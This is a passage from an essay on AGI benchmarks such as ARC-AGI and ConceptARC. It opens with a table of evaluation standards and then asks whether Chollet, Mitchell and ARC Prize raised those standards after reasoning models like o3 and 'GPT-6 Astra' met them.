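| Learn new tasks from little experience | Chollet, 2019 | Before |
| Keep computing low | Chollet, 2019, as a possible addition; part of the ARC Prize rules from June 2024 | Before o3-preview |
| Use new, hidden puzzles that vary each concept | Mitchell, 2021 | Before |
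| Do well on many variations of one concept | Moskvichev and colleagues, 2023 | Before o3 matched people |
| Leave no tasks that are easy for people but hard for AI | Chollet, December 2024 | After o3-preview; still open |
| Solve more problems with less | *Large Language Models and Emergence*, 2025 | After o3-preview, before GPT-6 Astra |
| State the intended rule as well as giving the right grid | Beger and colleagues, October 2025 | After o3-preview |
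| Use one rule in five ways | Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026 | After |
| Show open-ended innovation | ARC Prize, September 2026 | After GPT-6 Astra |

The dates show that some of the charge against the skeptics is unfounded. Chollet did not invent the concern about computing to belittle o3, although ARC Prize began to require cost figures only when it published o3's score. When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it also said that a perfect score would not prove AGI. When Astra took fewer actions than people, ARC Prize admitted that its expectation had been wrong.

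Several of the six principles also predate the reasoning models. Mitchell called for varied tests in 2021, and in 2022 she and Krakauer warned about shortcuts and called for research into how models reach their answers. In 2023 she co-authored the *Science* article "Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI". Her column *How do we know how smart AI systems are?* (Mitchell, 2023) appeared that July, more than a year before o1. It opens with Marvin Minsky's 1967 prediction that the problem of AI would be largely solved within a generation. Mitchell often cites failed predictions like this one as a warning to optimists, but her own surprise at the progress since 2021 suggests that pessimists need the same warning.

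Mitchell's doubt about o3-preview's training on ARC puzzles carries less weight because Chollet had published those puzzles as a training set. OpenAI broke no rule by using them, but doing so makes the score less impressive.

ConceptARC is the strongest case for the charge that skeptics raised their standards after models met them. In 2023, Mitchell's group wrote that doing well on many variations of a concept would be strong evidence of understanding it. When o3 matched people on the puzzles, the group no longer accepted correct grids alone and also asked for the rule behind each one. It had good reason to, because many of o3's correct grids came from unintended rules. Even so, o3 had met the group's 2023 standard, which turned out to be too weak.

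The group also treated low and high scores differently. In 2023 it took GPT-4's low score on text puzzles as evidence that the model lacked abstract reasoning. In 2025 it argued that o3's high score on the same kind of text puzzles was not enough to show abstract reasoning. By Mitchell's own fifth principle, low scores can mislead too, so the 2023 conclusion needed the same caution.

Mitchell's comments on transfer differ because she did not replace the old standard with a harder one. In 2021 she treated the failure to transfer as a telling weakness of AI. In 2026, when Strogatz offered her a possible example of success, she said she no longer knew how to apply the idea. That may be an honest response to a changed technology, but if a model trained on so much data can't demonstrate transfer by succeeding, its failures aren't evidence that it lacks the ability.

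Chollet wrote in December 2024 that we will know AGI has arrived when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. After Astra's success, ARC Prize said it was exploring how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves itself and then uses its new abilities to improve itself further. Ordinary people don't find it easy to design better AI systems, and many would struggle to come up with original ideas on demand. If ARC-AGI-4 is hard for ordinary people as well, it will be a different kind of test from its predecessors, and a low score on it won't show that AI falls short by Chollet's standard.
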